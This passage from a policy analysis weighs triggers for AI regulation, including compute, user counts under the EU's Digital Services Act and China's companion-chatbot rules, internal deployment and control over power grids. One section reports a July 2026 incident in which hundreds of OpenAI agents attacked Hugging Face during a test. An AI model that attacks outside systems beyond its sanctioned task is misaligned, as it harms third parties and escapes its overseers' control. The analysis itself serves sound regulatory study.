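Cloudflare's account doesn't give the training compute, so the last figure is only an illustration. It is based on a neural network with a million parameters, which is large for a model with 60 inputs, trained on 10 billion requests. Training compute is estimated by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of requests, and the European threshold of 10^25 is more than 100 million times the result. Every system in the table would also fail the generality clause in the European and state laws, and none would come close to passing a test for AGI.

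Supporters can reply that they never meant these triggers to cover such systems. Heim and Koessler, for example, want to use compute only as a first filter for general-purpose models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wants a frontier AI law to regulate large AI developers as companies, and its proposal expressly leaves aside narrow machine-learning systems.

This reply is a fair defence of a frontier AI law. Judging such a law by whether it could have prevented a trading accident would be a mistake, like judging securities law by whether it can prevent cyberattacks. But the defence works only if someone else is responsible for narrow systems, and if legislators who pass a frontier law don't mistake it for a complete law on dangerous AI. The premise about exclusion is therefore true, but its importance depends on how other laws deal with narrow systems.

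### Do sector rules fill the gap?

Many rules apply to an activity whatever tool a company uses for it. In Frazier and Reddie's comparison, pickup and Fiat drivers must obey the same speed limits and hold a licence. Finance has many rules of this sort, and the Knight case is a good test of them.

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, nearly two years before Knight's failure. It applies to brokers with access to the markets, regardless of how sophisticated their software is. They must have controls to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits, and the chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule in effect has an impact-based trigger, because a broker's duties begin when it gains the power to place orders.

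The rule covered Knight's router, so a gap in the law did not cause the failure. According to the SEC's order, Knight had been breaking the rule since at least July 2011. The SEC (2013) fined it $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what the accident had cost it, and required it to hire an independent consultant. This was the first enforcement action under the rule. A new AI law with the same duties would not have prevented the failure unless someone had checked Knight's controls beforehand.

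Before the flash crash, regulators had a safeguard based on impact. Circuit breakers would halt all US share trading if the market as a whole fell far enough, but the fall on 6 May did not trigger them, although some shares sold for a penny. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told senators that her agency was working with the exchanges on limits for individual stocks. By 10 June it had approved a trial in which any share in the S&P 500 would pause for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The original trigger was right to measure price falls, but it needed to measure them in individual shares as well as across the market. The SEC corrected this in five weeks because it already had the authority and the data.

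It is less clear that rules like these can cope with AI. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets. The committee called for an end to the "wait and see" approach and for stress tests based on market shocks from automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026).

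The Bank's deputy governor rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She argued that the Bank's approach to regulation is technology-neutral and focuses on outcomes. Since 2023, for example, banks have had principles for managing the risks of all their models, including AI models. She said the Bank was keeping under review whether AI required further safeguards. Financial firms did not yet seem to her to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, although she said the risks could grow quickly.

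Her letter also contains evidence for the other side. The Bank was still working with foreign counterparts on simulations to learn when AI trading agents might "herd", or all buy or sell together. Britain also has a scheme for supervising outside suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability. The committee wanted the government to bring the major AI and cloud providers into it by the end of 2026, but by April the government had not designated any companies. The scheme would cover a supplier like Cloudflare only if its failure endangered the financial system, regardless of the effect on other websites.

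By the end of June the Bank of England sounded more worried. It warned that AI trading agents acting identically could cause a market meltdown, according to *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor. The Bank was studying "kill switches" for the agents and calling for updated global rules.

Correlation, r, is the hardest term in the formula for a supervisor to estimate. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has proposed indicators for tracking how firms adopt AI and how much they depend on a few suppliers. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the board as saying that market correlations and dependence on outside suppliers are "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data are limited.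 A regulator may be able to count the decisions and measure the error rate, but it can't estimate r without knowing which firms use the same models and data.

So the general claim that other law is inadequate looks too strong in finance. Existing law covers the conduct, and financial regulators could fix the weaknesses in enforcement and in information about shared suppliers without a general AI law. Legal coverage varies more in other fields. The EU's Digital Services Act puts duties on very large platforms, but no comparable law covers every public agency that uses a simple algorithm to decide who looks suspicious. Van der Geest proposes setting requirements for each field, such as health care, criminal justice and finance, and assessing systems by their effects on people as well as their compute.

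### Biological design tools

In the trading failures, the outage and the recommender systems, the danger comes from reach or authority. Biological design tools are AI models that help scientists analyse or design biological sequences, such as those of proteins. They can speed up the search for new medicines, but they might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. That danger would come from a tool's strength in one domain, and a handful of users would be enough to create it.

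The 2023 US executive order on AI set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP but used a lower one, 10^23, for models trained on biological sequence data, as van der Geest notes. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach the lower threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens of such data. The thousandfold difference reflects a judgement that a specialised model can be dangerous with much less training than a general one. The lower threshold lapsed when President Trump revoked the order.

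The 2023 order showed that a law can use training compute without requiring generality. A biological model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have used ten times the compute set by the order's lower threshold. In the EU it would probably fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, because it performs a narrow range of tasks and generates neither language nor pictures. The lower threshold would have shared the usual weaknesses of compute as a measure, since developers also find ways to train biological models with less compute. It would also have treated a model for designing harmless enzymes the same as one trained on dangerous viruses. A regulator would therefore still need to look at the training data and the model's abilities.

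Counting users would be a poor substitute. Suppose that one user in a million would try to misuse such a tool. The chance that at least one person would try is about 0.1 per cent with 1,000 users and close to 100 per cent with 10 million. Yet even 10 million users is well below the 45 million at which the Digital Services Act's extra duties begin. A threshold low enough to catch the tool with 1,000 users would also catch many harmless products.

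### Is any of this catastrophic?

A sceptic can accept almost everything so far and still deny that narrow systems belong in a law on catastrophic AI. The flash crash was over within the hour, and exchanges cancelled the worst trades. Knight's accident nearly ruined the firm, but other investors gained or lost depending on which side of the distorted prices they were on. Cloudflare's engineers fixed its problem by replacing a file. The harm from recommender systems may be widespread, but nobody has shown that it threatens civilisation. None of these systems was close to being prepotent, since people could stop each of them once they understood the problem.

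The sceptic is right about these cases, and they should not be used as evidence that a narrow system could cause a global catastrophe. Making them larger does not obviously change that. If Knight's router had run at the same rate for a full trading day of six and a half hours, the loss would have been about $4 billion, but Knight's lenders and trading partners would probably have cut the firm off long before then.

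Biological tools are the best support for the premise about catastrophe, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading from person to person, whereas an exchange can cancel a trade and an engineer can restore an old file. But this argument rests on what could happen rather than on an actual case. Someone also still has to turn a design on a computer into a working organism, and if that laboratory work is the hardest step, a better design tool may add little to the danger.

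This uncertainty gives a legislator worried about catastrophe a reason to test the most capable biological tools, and perhaps to control access to them. It gives little support for an AI law that covers every narrow system with many users. The cases of bounded harm call for different measures, such as limits on what a program can do before a person approves it and a working way to stop it. These measures need to be in place before something goes wrong. The exchange could pause trading for five seconds in 2010 because it had already built the safeguard, while Knight had no procedure for halting its router when it malfunctioned.

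## Number of users and scale of deployment as triggers

The algorithm that ranks posts for a billion people falls outside every AI law described so far, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) probably covers it. The DSA puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the platform running the algorithm is that large, it must examine how the algorithm's design contributes to a list of harms, and then reduce them. These duties don't depend on how general the algorithm is or how much computation its training took.

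User numbers are the best-tested impact-based trigger, since the European Commission has been using them under the Digital Services Act since 2023. They suit harms that grow with a service's number of users, but are much less effective for a system that could do serious damage before it has any.

### What to count

A company could count the different people who use a system in a month, the businesses that buy access to it, or the copies people download. It could also count queries, meaning individual requests, or decisions, such as approving or refusing a card payment. For agents, it could count how many are running at once.

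These measures can rank the same systems in different orders, as three invented examples show.

| System | Monthly users | Business customers | Requests or decisions a month | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 50 million | 2,000 | 1 billion | None |
| Card-fraud filter | None | 40 | 3 billion | None |
| Office-agent service | 300,000 | 15,000 | 600 million | 2 million |

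The chatbot has the most users, the fraud filter makes the most decisions, and the agent service has the most business customers and running agents. A threshold of 45 million users would cover only the chatbot. Nobody logs in to the fraud filter, but it can refuse any cardholder's payment, so a law meant to protect people from wrongful refusals should count decisions.

Business customers are easy to count because they have contracts, and the EU's AI Act uses a figure of 10,000 registered business users as one sign of a model's impact. But this count is a poor measure of how many people a model affects. Suppose a supplier sells a model to 5,000 companies, each of which uses it to serve 20,000 people. The model reaches 100 million people if no two companies share a customer, but only 20,000 if they all serve the same ones. The supplier can't tell from its 5,000 accounts which figure is closer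 to the truth.

Download counts are even harder to interpret. One person may download a model and try it for only an afternoon, while a hospital group may download it once and use it on every patient. People can also share copies without downloading them from the original site.

Bommasani and colleagues' advice to start from the purpose of a rule therefore applies to these triggers too. They also recommend that lawmakers provide for replacing both the threshold and the measure itself as technology changes. For example, a law written in 2022 would probably not have counted the number of AI agents running.

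### How the Digital Services Act works

The process begins with the average number of monthly users in the EU, which online platforms and search engines have had to publish every six months since February 2023. The European Commission's report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) explains that the threshold of 45 million represents a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust the threshold if the population changes by at least 5 per cent from its 2020 level, but by late 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million.

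When a service reaches the threshold, the Commission designates it as a "very large online platform" or "very large online search engine". A company can't avoid designation by failing to publish its figures, because the text from the Council of the European Union allows the Commission to rely on any other information it has, provided it gives the company ten working days to respond. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. They end only if the service stays below the threshold for a whole year, which stops a service with about 45 million users from moving in and out of the rules every few months.

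A designated company must assess the risks that its service poses to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children, among other things. It must do this every year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, which may mean changing its algorithms. It must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Platforms that recommend content must offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

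Outside researchers can also apply for data. This partly solves the problem that only a platform can run an experiment large enough to detect small harms among its users, although access to data does not include permission to run the experiment.

By November 2025 the Commission had designated 23 platforms and two search engines, more than it had forecast when it proposed the law, and had withdrawn one platform's designation. It concluded that the threshold was well calibrated to catch services that might cause harm across society. Its report supports this mainly by showing that the rule quickly caught many kinds of service. The report doesn't compare the harm done by services above and below the threshold, so it provides stronger evidence that the process works than that 45 million users is the right number.

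A service that every resident of Sweden and Portugal used would have about 21 million users, less than half the EU's threshold for a "very large" service. It could dominate public debate in both countries, but national regulators would still have to rely on the law's ordinary duties.

### ChatGPT, the search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox in the top tier of the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, all three had declared at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier.

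The legal basis depended on the type of service as well as the number of users. The law applies to intermediaries, which broadly means services that store, carry or help people find content from others, and a chatbot that writes its own answers does not obviously fit. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT can answer questions "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine.

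Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million users OpenAI had most recently reported were only those who used ChatGPT's search feature, not all of its European users. The designation doesn't appear to separate search from ordinary chat, and they think it is unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function on its own. OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", and they see a case for treating chat as one of these.

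This leaves a gap for other AI services. A companion chatbot with 100 million European users might not count as a search engine if it never searched the web, or as a platform if its users couldn't share anything with the public. The harms the law names, such as damage to children's mental health, could be just as serious there. So the European user threshold applies only to certain types of service, much as the AI Act's compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models.

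Even so, designation helps outsiders look for harm. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using the law's data-access rules to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers will be able to make similar requests about how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources.

### China's lower numbers

China applies a user threshold to a much smaller group of services: AI systems that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in interim measures for the administration of humanised interactive services*, the government adopted the rules on 10 April 2026 and they took effect on 15 July.

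According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A service could therefore meet the first threshold even if most of its users had left, or meet only the second if it had fewer registered users but many of them were active.

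The European threshold for active users is 450 times the Chinese one. The difference is larger relative to population, since 100,000 people are about 0.007 per cent of China's 1.4 billion. A threshold this low would be unreasonable if it triggered all the European audit and data-access duties. It is easier to defend when it requires a second assessment of a service that the provider has already assessed.

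The assessment before launch is the more important difference because it doesn't depend on reach, so it can find a danger that is present from the first day. The later assessment can then deal with problems that only become apparent in use, such as lonely users spending eight hours a day with the chatbot.

### The cost of waiting for users

The main objection to user thresholds, which Transformer raised in 2024, is that by the time a regulator can measure a system's impact, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

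How late a user threshold is depends on how fast the service grows. Let D be the number of months in which its reach doubles, and L the number of months between reaching the threshold and designation. If growth is steady, then:

reach at designation = threshold × 2^(L/D)

If the regulator designates a service ten months after it reaches the threshold, a service whose user count doubles every 14 months will by then have about 1.6 times the threshold number of users. One whose user count doubles every two months will have 32 times the threshold number.

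ChatGPT's search feature has grown at both speeds. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two counts. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reports the third, which OpenAI published on 22 October 2025. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the most recent. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the change between consecutive counts.

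| Period ending | Average monthly EU users | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 2.7 months |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 3.9 months |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 15 months |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 27 months |

The Commission designated ChatGPT just over ten months after OpenAI first published a user count above the threshold. Growth had slowed by then, so the formula gives a factor of about 1.6 for this delay. But the formula applies to a delay that begins when a service has exactly 45 million users, and ChatGPT search already had 2.7 times that number in the first published count. The latest count published by the time of the designation was 3.5 times the threshold.

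The counting schedule caused the extra delay. The March 2025 figure was just below the 45 million threshold. If growth between the two counts was steady, the average passed the threshold around mid-April 2025, and OpenAI did not have to tell anyone for another six months. With ten more months for the decision and four before the duties begin, the whole process will have taken about 20 months.

An average also understates the current size of a fast-growing service. Suppose a service has 16 million users in its first month and doubles every two months. Its monthly figures would be about 16, 23, 32, 45, 64 and 91 million. The six-month average is 45 million, so the service only just meets the threshold, although it had about twice that many users in the last month.

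Counting users does not cause all of this delay. The fashion marketplace Shein reported 108 million monthly users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. The Commission cites Shein as proof that its process is fast. Deciding how to classify ChatGPT took much longer than comparing its user count with the 45 million threshold. In October 2025, Agence Europe considered ChatGPT's inclusion hypothetical because it was not strictly a search platform. Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, reported in April 2026 that the Commission was still assessing it. A law that applied to AI services by name could have saved most of those ten months.

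The EU's population also limits how bad the delay can get. The threshold is a tenth of the population, so a service can never exceed it by more than a factor of ten. Thirty-two times the threshold would be 1.44 billion people, more than three times the population. Queries, decisions and running agents have no such ceiling, so a factor of 32 is quite possible for those measures.

### Which harms can wait?

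The delay matters less for some harms than for others. Suppose a service grows exactly as ChatGPT search did and causes one extra case of illness a year for every 10,000 users. It would cause about 28,000 cases between passing the threshold in April 2025 and the start of the duties in January 2027. If use then stayed at its September 2026 level and nobody intervened, it would cause about another 18,600 cases a year. The rule would come too late to prevent about a year and a half's worth of harm at that rate, but it could still prevent all the harm that followed.

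A harm that needs only one bad user, such as the misuse of a biological design tool, might happen in the first week, and duties that took effect 20 months later would be too late to prevent it. Transformer's objection is convincing for dangers of this kind, but it doesn't show that user thresholds are wrong for recommender systems, whose effects build up over years.

The objection is also weaker for companies that are already designated. A user count brought them under the law, but they must now assess any feature likely to have a critical impact before introducing it, so the duty comes before the harm. A platform with 200 million users that adds an AI companion can reach more people in a day than a start-up reaches in its first year. The platform has to do its assessment beforehand, so the delay mostly benefits newcomers.

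### Lower thresholds and forecasts

A legislator could try to make up for the delay by setting a lower threshold. Each time the threshold is halved, a growing service crosses it one doubling time earlier. Going from the European threshold of 45 million to the Chinese threshold of 100,000 takes almost nine halvings, so a service whose reach doubles every two months would cross the lower threshold about 18 months earlier. That would nearly cover the 20 months that the European process took with ChatGPT.

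A lower threshold would cover many more services. How many more depends on how many small services there are for each large one. If halving the threshold always doubled the number of services above it, lowering it from 45 million users to 100,000 would increase the number of designated services in the EU from 28 to about 12,600. No regulator could review that many audits a year. A compromise is to impose light duties at a low threshold and more demanding ones at a high threshold. For example, a service might have to start publishing monthly user counts at 1 million users and complete its first risk assessment at 10 million, so that it was ready for the full duties at 45 million.

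Lowering a user threshold brings regulation forward the least when a service is growing fastest. If the number of users doubles every two months, halving the threshold triggers regulation two months earlier. For a service growing at ChatGPT search's latest rate, halving it triggers regulation more than two years earlier.

The other option is to act on forecasts. By spring 2025, ChatGPT search had grown from 11.2 to 41.3 million users in five months, so regulators could have predicted that it would soon pass 45 million. If the law had allowed designation based on forecasts, the Commission could have begun six months earlier.

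The same case shows that such forecasts can be poor over longer periods. Users almost tripled between the counts of March and September 2025. Extrapolating that growth would have given about 350 million users for March 2026, more than twice the actual number. Forecasts are therefore safer for judging whether a service is about to cross a nearby threshold than for estimating how large it will become. The company has the best data but would have an incentive to predict slow growth, so the regulator would need the monthly figures behind the forecast.

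If a forecast of user growth is too high, some companies will have prepared risk assessments for services that few people use. This seems a tolerable mistake if the early duties are light, and the law could release companies from those duties as soon as the growth fails to appear.

### An attack by agents with no public users

Neither remedy would have made a difference in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, because the public had no access to those agents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and investigated the incident, reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack.

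No threshold based on public users, whether 45 million or one, would have covered these agents, because OpenAI had not launched them and they had no public users. Forecasts would not have helped either, because there was no trend to project. Even a rule like China's, which requires an assessment before launch, would have applied too late.

A regulator could instead count agents. A threshold of 1,000 agents running at once would have covered the test, but it would also cover any business that used 1,000 agents to sort invoices, and it would miss a more capable group of 50. A company with enough free computers can also go from zero to 1,000 agents in minutes, so a report every six months, or even every day, could arrive after the agents had finished.

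The incident is a single case and the damage was far from catastrophic, but it shows that a system can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. Previously, the case against user thresholds had relied on hypothetical events. Lawmakers could use a compute threshold to require secure containment during tests, but as with the market access rule that Knight broke, the requirement would help only if someone checked that the company was complying.

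### Working inside the company

Developers also use their own systems every day, outside of testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. An internally deployed system does real work, unlike one still in development.

User numbers are almost useless for judging the risk of AI systems that a company uses only internally. A system that ran the research at a laboratory with 3,000 employees would have at most 3,000 users, less than a hundredth of a per cent of the European threshold. Yet Kwon and Casper argue that internal systems can be riskier than the public versions of the same model. Companies often remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, because they trust their staff and the safeguards get in the way of research. They may also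 let a system change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems on the company's own servers, which a customer's chatbot could not do.

Laws cover companies' internal use of AI unevenly, according to Kwon and Casper's review of the rules as of January 2026. The EU's AI Act appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", except those it builds and uses solely for scientific research. That exception is narrowly worded, but a system that designs new AI models could be described as either research or the company's main business. California's law expressly mentions internal use and calls for quarterly summaries of the risks, but it doesn't define "extensively", a word on which some of the duties depend. In the US Senate, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would be enforceable only once a company released a system to others.

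China's rules may have a similar gap. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* says that the December 2025 draft applied to services for the public and excluded companies' in-house use. That exclusion is reasonable in a law about emotional dependence on chatbots, but it means the rules can't serve as a model for regulating internal research systems.

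It is also harder to decide when to assess an internal system than a product. A product usually has a release date and a version number, which give regulators a natural time to assess it, but staff can continually adjust an internal system and connect it to new tools without announcing a new version. A quarterly summary would describe a system that had since changed. Kwon and Casper also see a circular problem, because regulators need information to know which companies to investigate but can often get it only through an investigation.

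They contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Most internal uses of AI are harmless office work, so the comparison is more persuasive for the few companies whose internal systems can modify the next generation of models than for firms that have written their own software assistants.

### Counting users, copies and agents

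Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose, gave them only 15 per cent for information about their models' downstream impact. The European user count for ChatGPT search exists because a law required it, and OpenAI says the figure is solely for complying with that law.

The DSA requires independent audits only after a service has been designated. If a company reports just under 45 million users, that count therefore gets no routine audit, although companies near the threshold have the strongest reason to understate their numbers. The Commission can ask how a company calculated its number, but only if it already suspects that something is wrong.

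A regulator could cheaply and independently check how many people use a popular consumer service by surveying a random sample. If 10 per cent of 10,000 people sampled across the EU said they had used the service in the past month, the usual margin of error would put the true number within about 3 million of 45 million. That would expose a company that reported 30 million. A survey wouldn't work for systems that people don't know they are using, such as fraud filters, or for very low thresholds. For example, a random sample of 10,000 people in China would include, on average, fewer than one user of a service with 100,000 users there.

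App stores could report how often people install and open AI applications. To estimate how many people a model reaches, a regulator would also need to know which model each application uses, because hundreds of applications may depend on the same one. If developers had to name their model supplier, the regulator could add up the figures for those applications, though it would double count some people who have several of them.

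Sites that host published models can count downloads and identify the versions that others have made from the original. These figures can help show which models are spreading, and a sudden rise could prompt a closer look. They should not be converted into a number of users by any fixed formula, because the host has no record of how a model is used once it is running on someone's own computer.

Cloud companies can see more, because they supply the computers that large models run on. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and finds that commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them. The ratings are one author's judgement, though a second person checked seven and gave the same rating for five. They also assume that the company running the model cooperates. None of the methods would be adequate against a company with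 the resources of a state.

Ansari points out that checking how people use models is harder than checking who trains them. A training run involves a large, identifiable customer who rents many chips for weeks, while use consists of vast numbers of small requests, many of them from other programs. Inspecting the requests would also reveal what people ask, including about their health and politics. A regulator seldom needs to inspect the requests to apply a threshold based on reach. Totals of accounts, requests and running agents would be enough, and the provider could supply them without handing over any conversations.

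Internal use needs a separate report because none of these outside sources would reveal it when a developer owns its computers. The most useful figures would be how many agents the company runs at once, how much computing time they receive and which systems they can change without a person's approval. A company should also have to report large increases as they happen rather than in the quarterly summary. Inspectors could check the report against the company's own access records, which any well-run laboratory keeps for security.

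## Control over critical infrastructure as a trigger

Lawmakers could make control the trigger for regulating AI in power grids, water supplies and payment networks. Duties would begin when an operator let an AI system change the state of a physical or financial system without prior human approval. Lawmakers could identify such systems from access records, which in a laboratory show the machines its AI systems can change on their own. An AI system can have a great deal of control even if it has only three users and took almost no compute to train.

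An operator sets an AI system's permissions to control infrastructure before switching the system on. A regulator could therefore apply the trigger before any harm occurs, which is seldom possible with a threshold based on user numbers. But lawmakers would have to decide how much control is enough to trigger regulation, and operators don't always know how much control they have given a system.

### Degrees of control

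An AI system has the least control when it only advises and a person decides. It has more when it acts unless someone vetoes its decision within a set time, and the most when it acts alone and people find out afterwards.

People can have less control over a plant than the formal arrangement suggests. If engineers approve every recommendation for a year without changing one, an "advisory" system is effectively running the plant. A veto does little if decisions arrive faster than anyone can read them. A regulator should therefore ask how often staff overrule the system, and could also give them deliberately bad recommendations in a simulator and count how many they catch.

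An AI system's control over infrastructure matters more when a larger share of the service relies on the system (dependence) and when people need longer to return to manual operation (reversion time). A system that runs a small pumping station on its own may matter less than one that supplies water to a whole city, even if people can veto the second system's orders.

### Half of a region's electricity

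Suppose a region uses 10,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity at 5 p.m. on a winter day. A narrow AI system dispatches 5,000 MW of it, meaning that it tells 80 power stations how much to produce. It can't do anything else. It sends each station a new figure every five minutes, which adds up to 960 orders an hour. An engineer checking them all would have less than four seconds for each.

Now suppose the software crashes. The stations continue at their last settings, so no lights go out at first. But production has to match demand continuously, and demand this evening is rising by 1,000 MW an hour. Stations outside the system's control have 1,500 MW to spare. The time available for people to take over is:

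spare capacity ÷ hourly rise in demand = 1,500 ÷ 1,000 = 1.5 hours

If engineers can take over by telephone in 45 minutes, nobody loses power. But if they need three hours because the people who used to do the job have retired, demand will have risen by 3,000 MW by then and the region will be 1,500 MW short, or about 12 per cent of what it needs.

A wrong order could be worse than a crash. If the system mistakenly shut down stations producing 2,000 MW, the spare capacity couldn't cover the loss, and some customers would lose power however quickly the engineers took over. Limiting the system's authority would help more than a faster takeover. If it could cut output by only 300 MW every five minutes without approval, and demand stayed steady, the spare capacity would cover the first five cuts. The engineers would then have 25 minutes to notice the problem before the sixth.

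A law might require the operator of any such system that acts without prior approval and dispatches at least 20 per cent of the region's supply to register it and report incidents. If reversion also took longer than the 90 minutes for which the grid can cope, the operator would have to hold regular drills and hire an outside auditor as well. Operators of the same software would then have different duties depending on how they used it.

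| How the operator uses the system | Share of supply | Reversion time | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| It advises and staff approve each order | 50% | 45 minutes | None |
| It acts unless staff veto an order | 50% | 45 minutes | Registration and incident reports |
| It acts alone | 50% | 3 hours | Registration, incident reports, drills and audits |
| It acts alone | 5% | 3 hours | None |

The first row contains a loophole, because the operator could avoid every duty by paying someone to click "approve" 960 times an hour. Lawmakers could close it by counting approval only if staff have enough time and information to refuse.

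The share of supply also depends on how the law measures it. These stations might run mainly on winter evenings and supply only 15 per cent of the region's electricity over a year. A 20 per cent threshold would cover the system if the law used the busiest hour, but not if it used the annual average. The busiest hour is the better measure because a failure would do the most harm then. A regulator could get all these facts from the operator's records and a drill, but not from tests of the software alone.

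### What AI laws require of infrastructure

The EU's AI Act already has a trigger of this general kind. Its "high-risk" category, which is separate from its rules for general-purpose models, includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system can fall into this category even if it is narrow and took little compute to train. Providers must manage the system's risks, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it, but EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027.

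Whether the Act covers the dispatcher depends on the meaning of "safety component". An explanatory recital in the Act as adopted in 2024 describes safety components as those that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a water-pressure monitor. A program that disconnects overloaded power lines seems to fit this description, but the dispatcher arguably doesn't, because the grid needs it to function. The Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so the operator couldn't rely on being exempt.

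Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act mainly limits the government's power to restrict computing, but it also covers critical infrastructure that AI controls "in whole or in part". The bill as introduced (Montana Legislature, *Right to Compute Act*, 2025) would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan.

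Legislators removed these requirements before they passed the act. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the operator must develop a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system, with no stated deadline. The policy must consider a recognised standard, though a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The section doesn't require the operator to submit the policy to anyone or to test it. The Mackinac Center, a think tank that supports such laws, claims in *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism, but only the original bill required one.

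Montana's legislators also narrowed the trigger. According to the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), the AI must make a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define, or be a substantial factor in one. The act exempts systems intended for a "narrow procedural task", as well as cybersecurity and networking tools. The dispatcher's operator could argue that adjusting power stations every five minutes is a narrow procedural task. A bot detector like the one involved in the Cloudflare outage would probably be exempt as a cybersecurity tool.

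These changes may also make a stronger rule harder to introduce later. The act allows government restrictions on computing only if they are necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but the final act instead lists ensuring that a facility develops a policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a Montana agency could still try to require a shutdown switch, but it would have to show that the requirement serves a compelling interest the act does not list.

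Other states have considered similar bills. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, as reported by a House committee, would require a policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards. The policy would have to conform to a recognised standard, whereas Montana's need only take one into account. Ohio's bill exempts AI that can only prepare decisions or carry out those a person has already made. This sensibly distinguishes systems that advise from those that act alone. New Hampshire's 2026 bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

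California's SB 1011 was more demanding. According to CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026), the bill as introduced in February 2026 would have required electricity and gas companies to let qualified staff override automated systems. Before fully deploying a high-risk system, a company would have had to file a safety plan and operate the system in a "staging mode". The company would also have had to report within 24 hours if the system contributed to an outage affecting more than 500 customers.

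By May, legislators had rewritten SB 1011 to have the state's utilities regulator set standards by 2028, including rules on human review. The sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, had the bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026). Another of his bills, SB 833, would require human oversight when state agencies use AI to run critical infrastructure. The state Senate passed it 37–0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025), but CalMatters' *SB 833* lists it as held in committee.

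The California Chamber of Commerce objected that SB 1011 defined an AI model so broadly that it would probably cover power-plant controls and outage-management software that utilities have used for decades (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 1011*, 2026). This is a reasonable complaint about paperwork, but separating AI from older software matters less for a trigger based on control, because faulty dispatch software can cause the same blackout whether its developers trained it on data or wrote its rules by hand. A law could instead exempt systems that little of the supply depends on.

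Louisiana's SB 474, the *Protecting Louisiana's Infrastructure from Artificial Intelligence Risk Act* (2026), wouldn't cover the dispatcher because it applies only to general models trained with more than 10^26 operations and some models distilled from them. The bill addresses the risk that a frontier model might attack infrastructure, but not the narrow systems that may already be running it.

### Systemic importance in finance

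Financial regulators have more experience of identifying companies whose failure would harm everyone else. The simplest rule is the US threshold of $250 billion in bank assets. Officials can apply it using a bank's accounts, but size doesn't always reflect importance. A payments company with $5 billion in assets might handle half a country's wages, while a bank with $260 billion in ordinary loans might have several rivals that could take over its customers.

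The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) selects technology suppliers by the damage their failure could do to the financial system. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* says the assessment covered systemic relevance, concentration risks, the scope of services and how easily customers could replace the supplier. Under DORA, replaceability depends on whether real alternatives exist and how hard it would be to move data and work to one of them.

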